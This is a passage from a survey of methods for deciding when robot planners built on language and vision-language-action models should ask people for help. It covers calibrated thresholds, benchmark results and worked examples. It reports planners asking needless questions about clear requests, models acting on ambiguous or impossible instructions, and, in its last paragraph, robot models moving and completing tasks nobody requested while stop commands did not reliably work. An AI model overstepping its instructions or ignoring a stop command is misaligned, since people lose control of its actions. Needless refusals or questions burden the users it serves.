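Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) report another test that supports this in *Introspective Planning*. They ran KnowNo on 200 clear requests, and it asked for help on 67% of them with GPT-3.5 and 36.5% with GPT-4 Turbo. Its success rate was slightly higher with GPT-4 Turbo, at 95% compared with 90.5%.

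Even perfect scores would not bring the help rate to zero when many requests are unclear. Liang and colleagues built another test set of 200 kitchen requests with the same mix of types as Ren's. Their percentages imply that 63 of these requests were clear and 137 had more than one valid option, so a planner that asked about every ambiguous request and no others would have asked in about 69% of cases. A help rate is hard to judge without knowing which requests the planner asked about. KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo came close to that 69% by asking in 72% of cases, but 30 of its 144 questions were about clear requests, and it failed to ask about 23 ambiguous ones.

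### Scoring whether an option is possible and safe

Some unnecessary questions arise because the language model gives a high probability to an option that is impossible or dangerous. LAP, the method of Mullen and Manocha, adds a score for this. In its most successful form in the kitchen, it works as follows:

1. The language model writes the options, and a program reads the probability of each letter, as in KnowNo.
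2. The program checks whether every object named in an option is on the list of objects found in the scene. The option gets 1 if they all are and 0 otherwise.
3. The language model receives the scene and one option at a time, with the question "Is this possible and safe given the provided knowledge of the scene?" The program reads the probability of the answer "True".
4. The program multiplies the three numbers.
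5. The robot keeps the options whose product exceeds a threshold. It acts if exactly one is left and otherwise asks.

This closely resembles SayCan, which multiplies usefulness by affordance, except that a text prompt replaces the value function. The method therefore needs no practice attempts, but the answer depends on what the model has learned about microwaves and bowls. The numbers in the following example are invented, and the list of objects contains no glass bowl.

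| Option | Letter probability | Objects present | Possible and safe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.456 |
| metal bowl in the microwave | 0.36 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| glass bowl in the microwave | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.30, KnowNo would keep the plastic and metal bowls and ask for help. LAP keeps only the plastic bowl, so the robot can act without asking. The second check can also be wrong, and a low safety score for the option the person wanted would remove it from the list.

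Mullen and Manocha tested LAP with GPT-4 on the requests from Ren's simulation and kitchen. At a plan success rate of 70% in the kitchen, the robot asked in 42% of cases with LAP and 63% with KnowNo. In the simulation, at a success rate of 60%, the help rate fell from 30.1% to 8.9%. Their kitchen robot had no arm, so it drove to the chosen object and a person put the object in its basket. The results therefore concern planning only.

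Mullen and Manocha ran both methods at many uncalibrated thresholds between almost 0 and 0.7 and compared help rates at equal success. The results therefore show that LAP's scores were better, but a user could not have chosen a success rate in advance. LAP could have the same guarantee as KnowNo if an engineer calibrated a threshold for the products, since conformal prediction works with any score fixed beforehand. The headline comparisons used success rates well below Ren's target of 85%, although Mullen and Manocha found a similar advantage at most other rates.

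In the simulation, which has few dangers, using only the check for named objects worked best. In the kitchen, combining the two checks worked better, and the improvement seemed largest for requests that involved safety. However, the check for named objects depends on an accurate list of objects. In 20 additional trials, a vision-language model called LLaVA wrote the list, and in four of them it included objects that weren't there, which lets options involving those objects pass the check. A third score, based on how confidently an object detector found each object in the image, helped screen out these options.

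LAP requires an extra call to the language model for each option, but a cheaper model can handle these calls. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of the stronger model for the safety question raised the help rate by less than 4% on average. Mullen and Manocha have since retitled their work *LBAP*, with a subtitle that describes the method as Bayesian inference, and presented it at the robotics conference IROS in October 2025.

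### Giving the model worked reasoning about similar requests

Liang and colleagues improve the scores by having the model reason about a request before it chooses a letter. Their method, introspective planning, first builds a collection of worked examples:

1. A person marks all the valid options for each of several hundred example requests.
2. The language model receives a request together with the marked options and writes an explanation of why they are valid.
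3. A program stores the request, the options and the explanation.

When a new request arrives, the program finds the three stored requests with the most similar wording and adds them to the prompt with their explanations. The model writes options and reasons about which ones fit the request and are safe. It then chooses an option's letter, and the program applies a calibrated threshold to the letter probabilities, as in KnowNo. If the model has just written that metal is unsafe in a microwave, it is likely to give the metal bowl a lower probability. Correct options also tend to score higher on the calibration examples, which raises the threshold and removes more irrelevant options.

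The calibration examples should not be among the stored ones. Otherwise the prompt would contain an explanation of the correct answer, and the model would look more confident than it will be on a new request.

Liang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen requests, including many where safety mattered. The two calibrated methods had a target of 85%. Over-asking is the share of clear requests that the robot asks about. Overstepping is the share of wrong or overconfident choices among cases where the robot acts without asking.

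| Method | Success | Help rate | Over-asking | Overstepping | Set exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Prompt Set | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% | 73.5% |
| Introspective planning, calibrated | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Introspective planning, uncalibrated | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% |

Calibrated introspective planning mainly cut unnecessary questions. In the set of 137 ambiguous and 63 clear requests, it asked 121 questions, compared with KnowNo's 144. It asked about only two of the clear requests, while KnowNo asked about 30, and it asked about five more of the ambiguous ones. Both methods had a success rate of 83%, slightly below the target but within the range expected by chance for 200 requests.

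Prompt Set did much better here than in Ren's simulation, probably because GPT-4 Turbo is better than PaLM 2-L at listing the plausible options. The uncalibrated version of introspective planning also has the model write out its list of valid options, and it beat the calibrated version on almost every measure. This may be partly because the letter probabilities have to add up to 1. If three drinks are equally suitable, even an ideal model gives each of them only about 0.33. Such cases lower the threshold, which lets irrelevant options pass in other cases. Liang and colleagues tried calibrating whole sets of valid options to avoid this problem, but the resulting prediction sets were even more cautious.

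The uncalibrated methods have no guarantee. On a test made up only of safety-critical requests, Prompt Set's success rate fell to 55%, while KnowNo, which is calibrated, still reached 83%. KnowNo did this by keeping many options, and 64% of its prediction sets included an unsafe one. Uncalibrated introspective planning reached 93% and included unsafe options in 6% of its sets. A high average on one test does not assure a user of the same result elsewhere, but good reasoning clearly helped more here than a calibrated threshold on poor scores.

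Giving the model the correct options when it writes its explanations seems to be essential. Liang and colleagues also tested retrieving explanations written without them, which was hardly better than simple prompting because the stored explanations were often misleading. Around 100 to 200 stored examples were enough for good results. The longer prompts roughly doubled the cost on the ordinary kitchen requests, from $4.80 for KnowNo to $9.80 for uncalibrated introspective planning.

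### Training the model to produce smaller sets

An engineer can also improve the scores by fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples of the task), but early attempts did not go well. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned an older GPT-3 model on thousands of examples, but it fitted those examples and did poorly on new ones. When Mullen and Manocha fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for their simulation, the help rate went up by 14% on average, mostly because they had left some kinds of ambiguity out of the training data.

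CoFineLLM takes the prediction sets into account during training. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, start from the usual aim of giving the correct action a higher probability. They add a penalty when the set contains the correct action but also a wrong one:

loss = −ln p(correct) + λ × penalty

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the correct action and its strongest rival both reach the threshold, the penalty is the rival's probability minus the threshold. Otherwise it is zero. With a threshold of 0.20, three cases can arise:

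| p(correct) | p(strongest rival) | Penalty | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | pushes the rival out of the set |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0 | leaves the set as it is |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | only raises the correct action |

In the last case, the model is confidently wrong, and shrinking the set would not help. The first term of the loss is large, so training mainly pushes the model toward the correct answer. The model's probabilities change during training, so the program regularly recalculates the threshold from a set of calibration examples. In practice, a smooth curve replaces the sharp condition that the correct action must reach the threshold, because training depends on measuring how small changes in the model affect the loss.

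Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, on 4,000 missions in a simulated grid world and tested it on 400 new ones. A typical mission was to put a yellow ball next to a red key, and the model chose each step from six actions such as "turn left" and "pick up". The table compares CoFineLLM with ordinary fine-tuning, which leaves out the penalty.

| Target | Steps with a question, ordinary | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Missions without questions, ordinary | Missions without questions, CoFineLLM |
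|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Before any fine-tuning, the model had to ask at every step to reach the 95% target. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 12.7% of steps, and the penalty lowered it further to 9.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the task. The penalty's additional gain is useful at moderate targets but almost disappears at 96%.

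An earlier training method, designed for image classifiers, made no progress and left the help rate at 100%. Its loss used the prediction sets but left out the usual term for the correct answer. Because Gemma3-1B started out confidently wrong, small changes in its weights hardly affected that loss, so the gradient was too small to guide training.

Unlike the kitchen requests, these missions, such as "Pick up the yellow ball," are clear, so every question results from the model's lack of skill, and an ideal planner would never ask. CoFineLLM has shown that training can remove such questions, at least for a small model in a simple world. It has not shown that a model trained this way asks when a person says "the bowl" and there are two. In another test, with 80 missions in a different grid involving cars and fire hydrants, the help rate fell from 11.7% to 6.0%, but the types of request were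 the same as before.

### When a model hides its token probabilities

KnowNo, LAP and the calibrated form of introspective planning all need the probability of each letter, which not every model provides. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) could obtain token probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 but not for its successors GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

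A program can instead count how often each answer comes up in repeated runs, as ConceptBot and Ensemble Set do. Ren and colleagues found that Ensemble Set achieved high success with few questions when the target was moderate, but it needed 20 times as much computation. Repeated runs can also miss the correct option. If the model chooses it in 5% of runs, it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never appearing in 20 independent runs and so scoring zero. If the correct option scores zero in more than a share ε of the calibration examples, the threshold drops to zero and the robot has to keep every option. Ensemble Set did not use a calibrated threshold, and Ren and colleagues suggest combining it with calibration in future work.

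The model can also state its probabilities in writing. Poelitz and colleagues tried this with a puzzle where GPT-4.1 had to choose one of 24 pieces based on a person's description. They compared the stated probabilities with the token probabilities for the same 554 choices, 53% of which were correct.

| Source of the probability | Average confidence | Chance of ranking a correct choice above a wrong one |
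|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 97% | 64.4% |
| Stated probabilities | 55% | 64.8% |

The stated probabilities were far better calibrated. This advantage matters less for a robot that uses conformal prediction, because the method adjusts its threshold to account for overconfident scores. Such a robot needs scores that separate right from wrong choices, and the two kinds were almost equal at this. Neither was very good, since guessing would rank a correct choice above a wrong one 50% of the time. The result suggests that a planner loses little by using stated probabilities when the others are hidden, but with either kind it would have to ask often to reach a high target.

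Developers can also use a language model's internal features if they have access to them. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) describes small networks that take these features as input and estimate, among other things, how clear a task is and how familiar it is to the model.

### How often recent models ask without a rule

A separate rule for when to ask would be unnecessary if current models already asked whenever they were likely to be wrong. Poelitz and colleagues tested whether models do this, using the same puzzle. A person sees a target pattern and describes the pieces, while the model sees the 24 available pieces but not the pattern. They replayed about 550 recorded instructions to each of three models, showing the pieces either as images or as a written list, and counted how often the model asked for clarification.

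| Model | Asked, images | Asked, written list | Wrong piece when it acted, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 33.3% |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, but it asked much less often than GPT-5 and still chose the wrong piece in a third of the cases where it acted. When the models did ask, their questions were usually specific and named the piece causing the confusion.

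To test whether the models asked at the right moments, Poelitz and colleagues used the original recordings, in which an AI had already placed a piece. They compared the instructions that AI had got wrong with those it had followed correctly. With images, GPT-5 asked questions on 22.3% of the first group and 11.1% of the second, so it asked more when the instruction was difficult. With the written list, the rates were 29.4% and 26.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 with images asked questions on 2.9% and 3.4%, which shows no sign that it asked more about difficult instructions. The comparison is indirect, because an instruction that misled the recorded AI might not mislead a newer model.

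All three models were more likely to hold back when they spread their stated probabilities over many pieces, but this spread was a weak sign of error. A rule that flagged every choice with above-median spread would have flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong placements and 41% to 48% of the correct ones.

The models' willingness to act depended heavily on the kind of uncertainty. Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer in steps, from a full description of the piece to "Place the next piece". When given images, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 placed a piece about 23 to 24 percentage points less often with each step. In another experiment, the researchers kept the instruction the same and added pieces that looked like the right one. Accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, but the models hardly ever became more reluctant to act. They often moved most of their probability to a single wrong piece instead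 of dividing it among the similar ones. The request for "the bowl" when there are two bowls on the counter is closer to this second experiment, in which the models gave little sign that they might be wrong.

These results come from a puzzle with no robot, and the test did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which now control some robots. A different prompt might also produce more questions. Still, the tested models made frequent errors and rarely asked questions, which is a reason not to rely on the model alone to decide when the robot should ask for help.

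People may not catch the errors either. In a second part of the study, 167 participants read the model's messages without seeing which piece it had placed. With the original messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and 79% of correct ones. When the messages described the piece precisely and expressed doubt about some of the placements the researchers knew to be wrong, participants accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the correct ones. When the spread of the model's probabilities determined which messages expressed doubt, they accepted 50% of the wrong placements and 60% of the correct ones.

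## Telling an unclear request from a task the robot cannot do

A robot using KnowNo asks a person which step they meant, then assumes it can carry out that step. A robot using SayCan estimates whether each skill will work, but it never asks for clarification. A household robot has to handle both unclear requests and tasks it cannot do, and it has to tell them apart because they need different remedies.

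In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) describe a robot arm that has to insert a block into one of two holes. A person tells it to use the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If the robot can reach both holes, the only problem is ambiguity, and the robot can resolve it by asking whether the person is left-handed. If the person clearly asks for the left hole but every movement the robot can produce ends at the right one, the problem is incapability, and asking what the person wants won't help. Someone has to demonstrate the movement or take over the controls. If the block is too wide for the hole, a demonstration won't help either, and the robot should refuse.

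If a robot mistakes a task it cannot do for an unclear request, it asks a question, gets a clear answer and fails anyway. If it makes the opposite mistake, a person has to steer the arm when a one-word answer would have been enough.

### Choosing among movements the robot can make

Yuan and colleagues call their method uncertainty-aware policy steering, or UPS. It works with any policy that can produce different movements in the same situation. They used a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a movement, so each run can give a different result. UPS then works as follows:

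1. The policy proposes ten movements from the current camera images.
2. A world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after a movement, predicts the outcome of each one.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as that the robot inserts the block into the right hole.
4. The program merges descriptions with the same meaning and adds the option "none of the above".
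5. A vision-language model gives each option a probability, and the program keeps the options that reach a calibrated threshold.

The policy plans only a short stretch of movement at a time, often too short to show which hole the arm is heading for. The program therefore passes the last predicted image back to the policy, which proposes the next stretch. It repeats this until it has predicted a whole phase of the task, such as grasping or placing. The robot stays still in the meantime.

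In KnowNo, a language model writes the options, and some of them may be beyond the robot. In UPS, every option except "none of the above" describes a movement that the policy has just proposed. With invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.30, three cases can arise:

| Request | What the ten movements do | Right hole | Left hole | None of the above | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the right hole" | some go right, some left | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 | acts |
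| "my dominant-hand side" | some go right, some left | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | asks which hole |
| "the left hole" | all go right | 0.06 | – | 0.94 | asks for a correction |

After the person answers a question, the vision-language model rewrites the request to include the answer, and the program scores the options again. This second round may show that the robot also cannot do the task. For example, if the person answers "left" but all ten movements go right, only "none of the above" remains, and the robot asks for a correction.

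UPS has no separate response for tasks that nobody could do with this robot. For example, if a block is too wide for the hole, "none of the above" still leads to a request for a correction, and the person has to realize that the task is impossible.

### A score that keeps every plausible reading

UPS calibrates its threshold with conformal prediction and treats a whole task as one example, as KnowNo does. The difference lies in the nonconformity score:

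score = 1 − the lowest probability of any correct option at any step

When several options are acceptable, KnowNo uses the most probable one at each step. Suppose a person asks the robot to put a cup in a bin, and the model gives the left bin 0.55 and the right bin 0.40. If both are correct, KnowNo's score is 0.45 and the UPS score is 0.60. The higher score lowers the threshold, so the robot keeps more options under UPS. In return, the UPS prediction set contains all the correct options at the chosen rate, whereas KnowNo guarantees only one of them. The robot is then less likely to pick a bin without telling the person there was a choice.

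This makes the threshold depend heavily on the ambiguous examples. Two options that share the probability can't both exceed 0.5, so an example with two correct options scores at least 0.5. Yuan and colleagues used 80 calibration examples, half of them ambiguous, and a target of 85%, so the rule picks the 69th smallest score. Nearly all the ambiguous examples scored between 0.5 and 0.7, which puts the threshold between 0.3 and 0.5.

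The score also leads the robot to ask some unnecessary questions. One request that the researchers labeled ambiguous was to move the cup into "any bin" so that the table was usable. A person who says this presumably doesn't mind which bin the robot chooses.

### Guessing the hidden intent first

A vision-language model that has to choose directly among the options tends to be overconfident. If all ten movements put the block in the right hole, the model gives that option almost all the probability, even though the person may be left-handed. UPS reduces this by splitting the judgment into parts. The model lists what the person might want, estimates how likely each intent is, and then scores the options for each intent separately. The program combines the results:

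p(option) = sum over intents of p(option | intent) × p(intent | request)

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 that the person means the right-hand hole and 0.4 that they mean the left-hand one. All the proposed movements go to the right-hand hole. If the person wants that hole, moving there gets a probability of 0.95 and "none of the above" gets 0.05. If they want the left-hand hole, these two probabilities are reversed.

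- Right hole: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59
- None of the above: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41

With a threshold of 0.30, both options remain and the robot asks. Without the separate step, it might have inserted the block at once.

Combined with conformal prediction, these scores reached the target coverage with fewer questions than the alternatives. When the model reasoned step by step before scoring, it found ambiguity almost everywhere, so the robot asked a question nearly every time. Yuan and colleagues had the model state its probabilities in writing. When they used token probabilities instead, the scores often favored one option so strongly that other valid options were left out. This result supports stated probabilities more strongly than the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues does.

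### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The researchers tested UPS on three tasks: placing a square nut on a peg in simulation, putting a cup in one of two bins with a real arm, and inserting a block with the same arm. The table gives success rates for the first two. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so one trial changes it by five percentage points. Forewarn, an earlier method, also predicts and describes outcomes but does not calibrate the choice.

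| System | Cup, clear request | Cup, ambiguous request | Nut, clear request | Nut, ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 45% | 25% |
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0% |
| UPS with questions | 85% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| UPS with questions and learned corrections | 90% | 80% | 70% | 65% |

For clear requests, most of UPS's gain came from predicting outcomes and choosing among them, which Forewarn also does. Calibration and asking questions helped mainly when the request was ambiguous. For ambiguous requests involving the cup, Forewarn chose a movement that failed in 40% of trials, while UPS did so in 10%. With the nut, Forewarn rejected usable movements in 60% of trials and never succeeded.

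The last row includes what the robot learned from people. When only "none of the above" remains, the robot starts one of its movements and a person corrects it with a hand-held controller. The program records the difference between the person's movement and the policy's. One small network learns to predict this difference and another learns when to apply it, while the original policy stays unchanged. In later trials, only half of the ten proposed movements include the learned corrections, so the robot keeps its earlier abilities. An engineer must then recalibrate, because the proposed movements have changed.

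In the ambiguous cup trials, learning cut the share of cases in which the robot rightly reported that it couldn't do the task from 25% to zero. Success rose by 15 points, but the share of failed movements also rose, from 10% to 20%. The two extra failures in 20 trials could be chance, or a robot with more abilities may make mistakes in situations where it used to stop.

UPS needed less physical help than two older ways of collecting corrections. In one, a person watches the robot and steps in whenever they choose. In the other, the robot asks for help when several copies of its policy predict different next movements. The table shows the average share of steps with human intervention, counting each spoken question as one step.

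| Method | Cup | Block | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS | 6% | 5% | 5.8% |
| Person decides when to step in | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Robot asks when its policies disagree | 16% | 26% | 27% |

The difference between UPS and the watching person is small for the block, but the figures leave out the time that person spends watching.

The UPS guarantee counts a justified request for help as a success, so a robot could meet an 85% target while completing far fewer tasks on its own. The guarantee also assumes that the world model predicts outcomes correctly and that the descriptions match those outcomes. If the world model shows the block sliding into the hole but the real block jams, the robot acts without asking for help and fails. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower results with the nut and the block, where small errors in contact matter most, to the world model.

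### Signals inside a vision-language-action model

A VLA normally has no list of options to score. UPS could supply one, but this requires a world model and several calls to a vision-language model. Many researchers therefore look for a sign of uncertainty in the VLA itself that takes less computation to obtain.

| Signal | How a program obtains it | A harmless reason for a high level of uncertainty |
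|---|---|---|
| Spread of sampled actions | runs the VLA several times on the same input and compares the movements | there are several good ways to do the task |
| Token entropy | measures how evenly the VLA divides probability among possible movements | the choice doesn't affect the outcome |
| Attention entropy | measures how evenly the network spreads its attention over objects | any of the matching objects would do |
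| Predicted success | trains a second network on past attempts and their outcomes | the second network has seen few similar situations |

Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

It is zero if one possibility has all the probability and highest if all are equally likely. Two equally likely possibilities give about 0.69.

A policy's actions can vary even when the robot is likely to succeed. For example, a policy that grasps a cup sometimes by the handle and sometimes by the rim can have a high success rate. This probably explains why the robot that asked whenever its policies disagreed needed so much help. *LM-X* (2026) likewise argues that when VLAs generate movements from random noise, variety among the samples can reflect either valid alternatives or unpredictable control. It therefore trains the network to predict the size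 of its own errors along with each movement. According to the paper, even this estimate does not establish that the robot is safe in situations unlike its training.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a VLA being uncertain about a choice that doesn't affect the task. While an empty hand moves towards an object, it makes no difference whether the gripper is open or closed. If the people who recorded the training data opened and closed it at random, the VLA will be very uncertain about the gripper during that movement.

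Low spread also doesn't guarantee that the robot will do what the person wants. In the block example, all ten movements went to the right-hand hole, so their outcomes agreed, but all were wrong for a person who wanted the left-hand one.

### Why averaging hides the dangerous moment

A common approach averages the token entropy over a whole attempt. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this can be useless for long tasks. Suppose a robot makes 200 movements, and the entropy is 2.5 for ten of them, during a bad grasp, and 0.5 for the rest. The average is only 0.6, so a successful attempt with a steady entropy of 0.7 would look riskier.

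To fix this, they average over a short window, slide the window along the attempt and keep the highest average. With a window of ten movements, the failed attempt in the example gets 2.5 and the successful one gets 0.7. They also give more weight to moments when the arm moves back and forth, and to the directions of movement that matter most for predicting failure, especially the gripper.

They tested this on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, with OpenVLA, an open-source VLA that describes each movement with seven values, each chosen from 256 options. The table shows the chance that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%.

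| How the entropy is combined | Tasks about spatial relations | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole attempt | 84.5% | 46.8% |
| Highest window | 90.8% | 69.9% |
| Highest window, more weight on unsteady movement | 91.9% | 73.8% |
| Full method, with weights for each direction | 93.6% | 83.8% |

Using the highest single value instead of a window did worse than the plain average, because successful attempts also have brief spikes. Part of the improvement depends on tuning. When Tang and colleagues applied the settings from the spatial tasks to the long ones, the result was 71.5% instead of 83.8%. An engineer would therefore want recorded successes and failures from the robot's own tasks to tune the settings.

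### Predicting success from past attempts

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues record many attempts, note whether each one succeeded, and train a small network to predict success from what has happened so far in an attempt. They show that the predictor with the lowest squared error is the policy's value function. Temporal-difference learning, which SayCan used to learn its affordances, can therefore also calibrate a VLA's confidence.

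Suppose the network gives 0.7 just before a grasp and 0.2 just after the hand closes on nothing. Temporal-difference learning moves the earlier prediction towards 0.2. Ordinary training would instead move every prediction directly towards the final outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The table gives the Brier score on tasks that the small network hadn't seen in training. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the outcome, so lower is better. The two trained networks received only information about the VLA's token probabilities. π0-FAST is another VLA that produces movements as tokens.

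| VLA and robot | Running average of token entropy | Network with ordinary training | Network with temporal-difference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.273 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.432 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.339 | 0.243 | 0.228 |

The raw probabilities predicted success poorly and were mostly close to chance at telling failed attempts from successful ones. Training on outcomes made them useful, though not everywhere. With the Franka arm, where half of the attempts succeeded, they scored 0.228 (lower is better), hardly better than the 0.25 a program would get by always predicting 50%. A network that read the VLA's internal features instead scored 0.215. On the WidowX arm, SAFE, an earlier failure detector, ranked attempts more accurately than temporal-difference training did.

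*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) supports the general approach. In its tests with π0-FAST on LIBERO, a learned uncertainty predictor was better than action entropy for deciding when to call an expert.

A robot can stop when its predicted success falls too low. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues set the threshold for stopping with conformal prediction, using only successful attempts. A new attempt that would succeed then has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of running without interruption. This limits false alarms, but the robot may still continue many attempts that will fail. KnowNo's guarantee instead limits missed errors.

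Predicted success mainly helps identify tasks the robot cannot do. It can miss an unclear request, as in the example of the two bowls, where predicted success may be high for both. To detect ambiguity, the program has to compare the request with the objects in the scene.

### Measuring ambiguity by attention

Darabi and Trivedi (2026) do this in *ProGAL-VLA*. Their system places an extra stage between the instruction and the VLA:

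1. A vision-language model turns the instruction into a short goal, such as "grasp green mug".
2. An object detector finds the objects in view, and a program places them in a three-dimensional map.
3. An attention layer compares the goal with each object and gives the objects weights that add up to 1.
4. If the entropy of the weights is high, the system outputs a request for clarification. Otherwise it passes the weighted result to the VLA, which acts on it without seeing the original instruction.

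With three objects weighted 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.39, and the robot can act. With two matching blocks and weights of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, the entropy is about 0.83, and the robot would ask for help if the entropy limit were set suitably. During training, the system learns to match each goal to the object nearest the robot's hand at the end of that step in a demonstration.

Darabi and Trivedi built a simulated test with 2,400 instructions, half of them ambiguous. A scene might contain two red blocks, a blue block and a red apple. "Pick up the blue block" is then clear, but "get the red one" could mean any of three objects. They compared the system with OpenVLA, the model it is built on.

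| System | Asked when the instruction was ambiguous | Succeeded when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9% | 74% |
| ProGAL-VLA without training to match goals to objects | 42% | 82% |
| ProGAL-VLA | 81% | 89% |

Asking more often did not make the system worse at handling clear instructions. The comparison with OpenVLA is somewhat uneven because OpenVLA has no way to detect ambiguity. The middle row is more informative, since it suggests that adding an attention layer is not enough and the system must also learn which object each goal refers to.

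The test covers only objects that share a name, color or size, and the system's single signal for requesting clarification does not identify the missing information. The system also acted on about one in five ambiguous instructions instead of asking for clarification. It has no calibrated guarantee limiting how often this happens, although an engineer could calibrate the entropy threshold on examples.

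Attention entropy is a poor sign that a robot cannot do a task. If the only green mug is out of reach, all the attention may go to that mug, making the entropy low. A missing object can cause the same problem. Attention weights add up to 1 even if nothing matches, so in a scene with one block and no mug, a request for the mug gives the block a weight of 1 and an entropy of zero. A robot that relies on attention entropy needs another check for whether the object is there and whether the robot can handle it.

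### Robots that stop and wait for help

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CollabVLA*, built a VLA that can reflect on its situation in words and ask a person for guidance when it is uncertain or has failed repeatedly. A robot from the Technical University of Munich simply stops when it encounters a situation it can't handle and waits for help, according to the university announcement *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (idw, 2026). A researcher then works through the movement with the robot, and the recording becomes new training data.

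The team, led by Ralf Römer and Angela Schoellig, uses comparatively small language models so the robot can react quickly. New training can make a network worse at what it learned before. To avoid this, the researchers store each new skill in an adapter, a small addition to the network, and the system selects the right one for each task. According to idw, training specifically on uncertain situations reduces the training needed by up to 20%.

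The announcement describes two methods that the group appears to have published separately. The uncertainty estimate probably comes from *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). That paper estimates epistemic uncertainty, which results from too little training on similar situations, in VLAs that turn random noise into movements. Epistemic uncertainty is a better basis for requesting a demonstration than the spread of actions, because a demonstration supplies the missing experience. In tests on LIBERO, choosing new demonstrations by this estimate required at least 22% fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. The adapters probably come from *CLARE* (2026).

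*RECALL* (2026) also found that demonstrations from uncertain situations trained a VLA better than demonstrations collected without regard to uncertainty. Demonstrations starting at the first uncertain moment of each attempt were enough, so the person does not have to help at every later one.

It is reasonable for a robot to stop when it cannot do a task, and stopping is almost always safer than guessing if the robot can do so without dropping something. But if it stops without saying why, the person has to work out what is wrong. If the request was ambiguous, they may demonstrate a whole movement that the robot could already perform.

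### Instructions that rest on a false premise

Some clear instructions can't be carried out because they assume something untrue. A person may ask for a mug that isn't on the table, or for the bowl to the left of a plate when the only bowl is on the right. The robot should then stop or tell the person about the mistake.

Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight vision-language-action models (VLAs) on impossible instructions in *ConflictVLA-Bench*. They rewrote the instructions for LIBERO tasks so that nobody could follow them, and left the scenes unchanged. The 1,413 cases fall into four groups: instructions that contradict themselves, mention objects that aren't there, assume false spatial relations or ask for physically impossible actions. For each case, they compared the robot's behavior with the same VLA's attempt at the original, valid instruction from the same starting position.

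The VLAs often carried out the original task anyway. The table shows five of the eight.

| VLA | Completed the task with a valid instruction | Completed the original task despite the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% |

Across the eight models, this happened in an average of 70% of cases with contradictory instructions, 64% with missing objects, 51% with false spatial relations and 47% with impossible actions. The researchers used versions of the VLAs prepared for LIBERO, so a familiar scene may have prompted a familiar movement regardless of the instruction. The rates could differ in a new kitchen.

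The recordings suggest that OpenVLA's low rate reflects failed attempts rather than caution. Hou and colleagues examined cases in which a VLA succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the false one. Depending on the model, the hand still moved on average 59% to 74% as far towards the original object as in the successful attempt. The size of the movements fell by 13% to 37%, compared with 100% for a robot that refused and stood still. They call this pattern "Failed Persistence", in which the robot keeps pursuing the task and fails for some other reason, such as a missed grasp. The pattern occurred in all eight models, though not in every failure. If a test counts only completed tasks, many of these failures will look like refusals.

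These VLAs had no standard way to refuse in words, so their clearest refusal was to stand still. Even standing still may be difficult for current models. Hintze reports in *KI-Roboter können offenbar nicht nichts tun* that six robot models in a simulation began to move without any instruction. Five of them completed tasks that nobody had requested, and telling them to stop did not reliably work.

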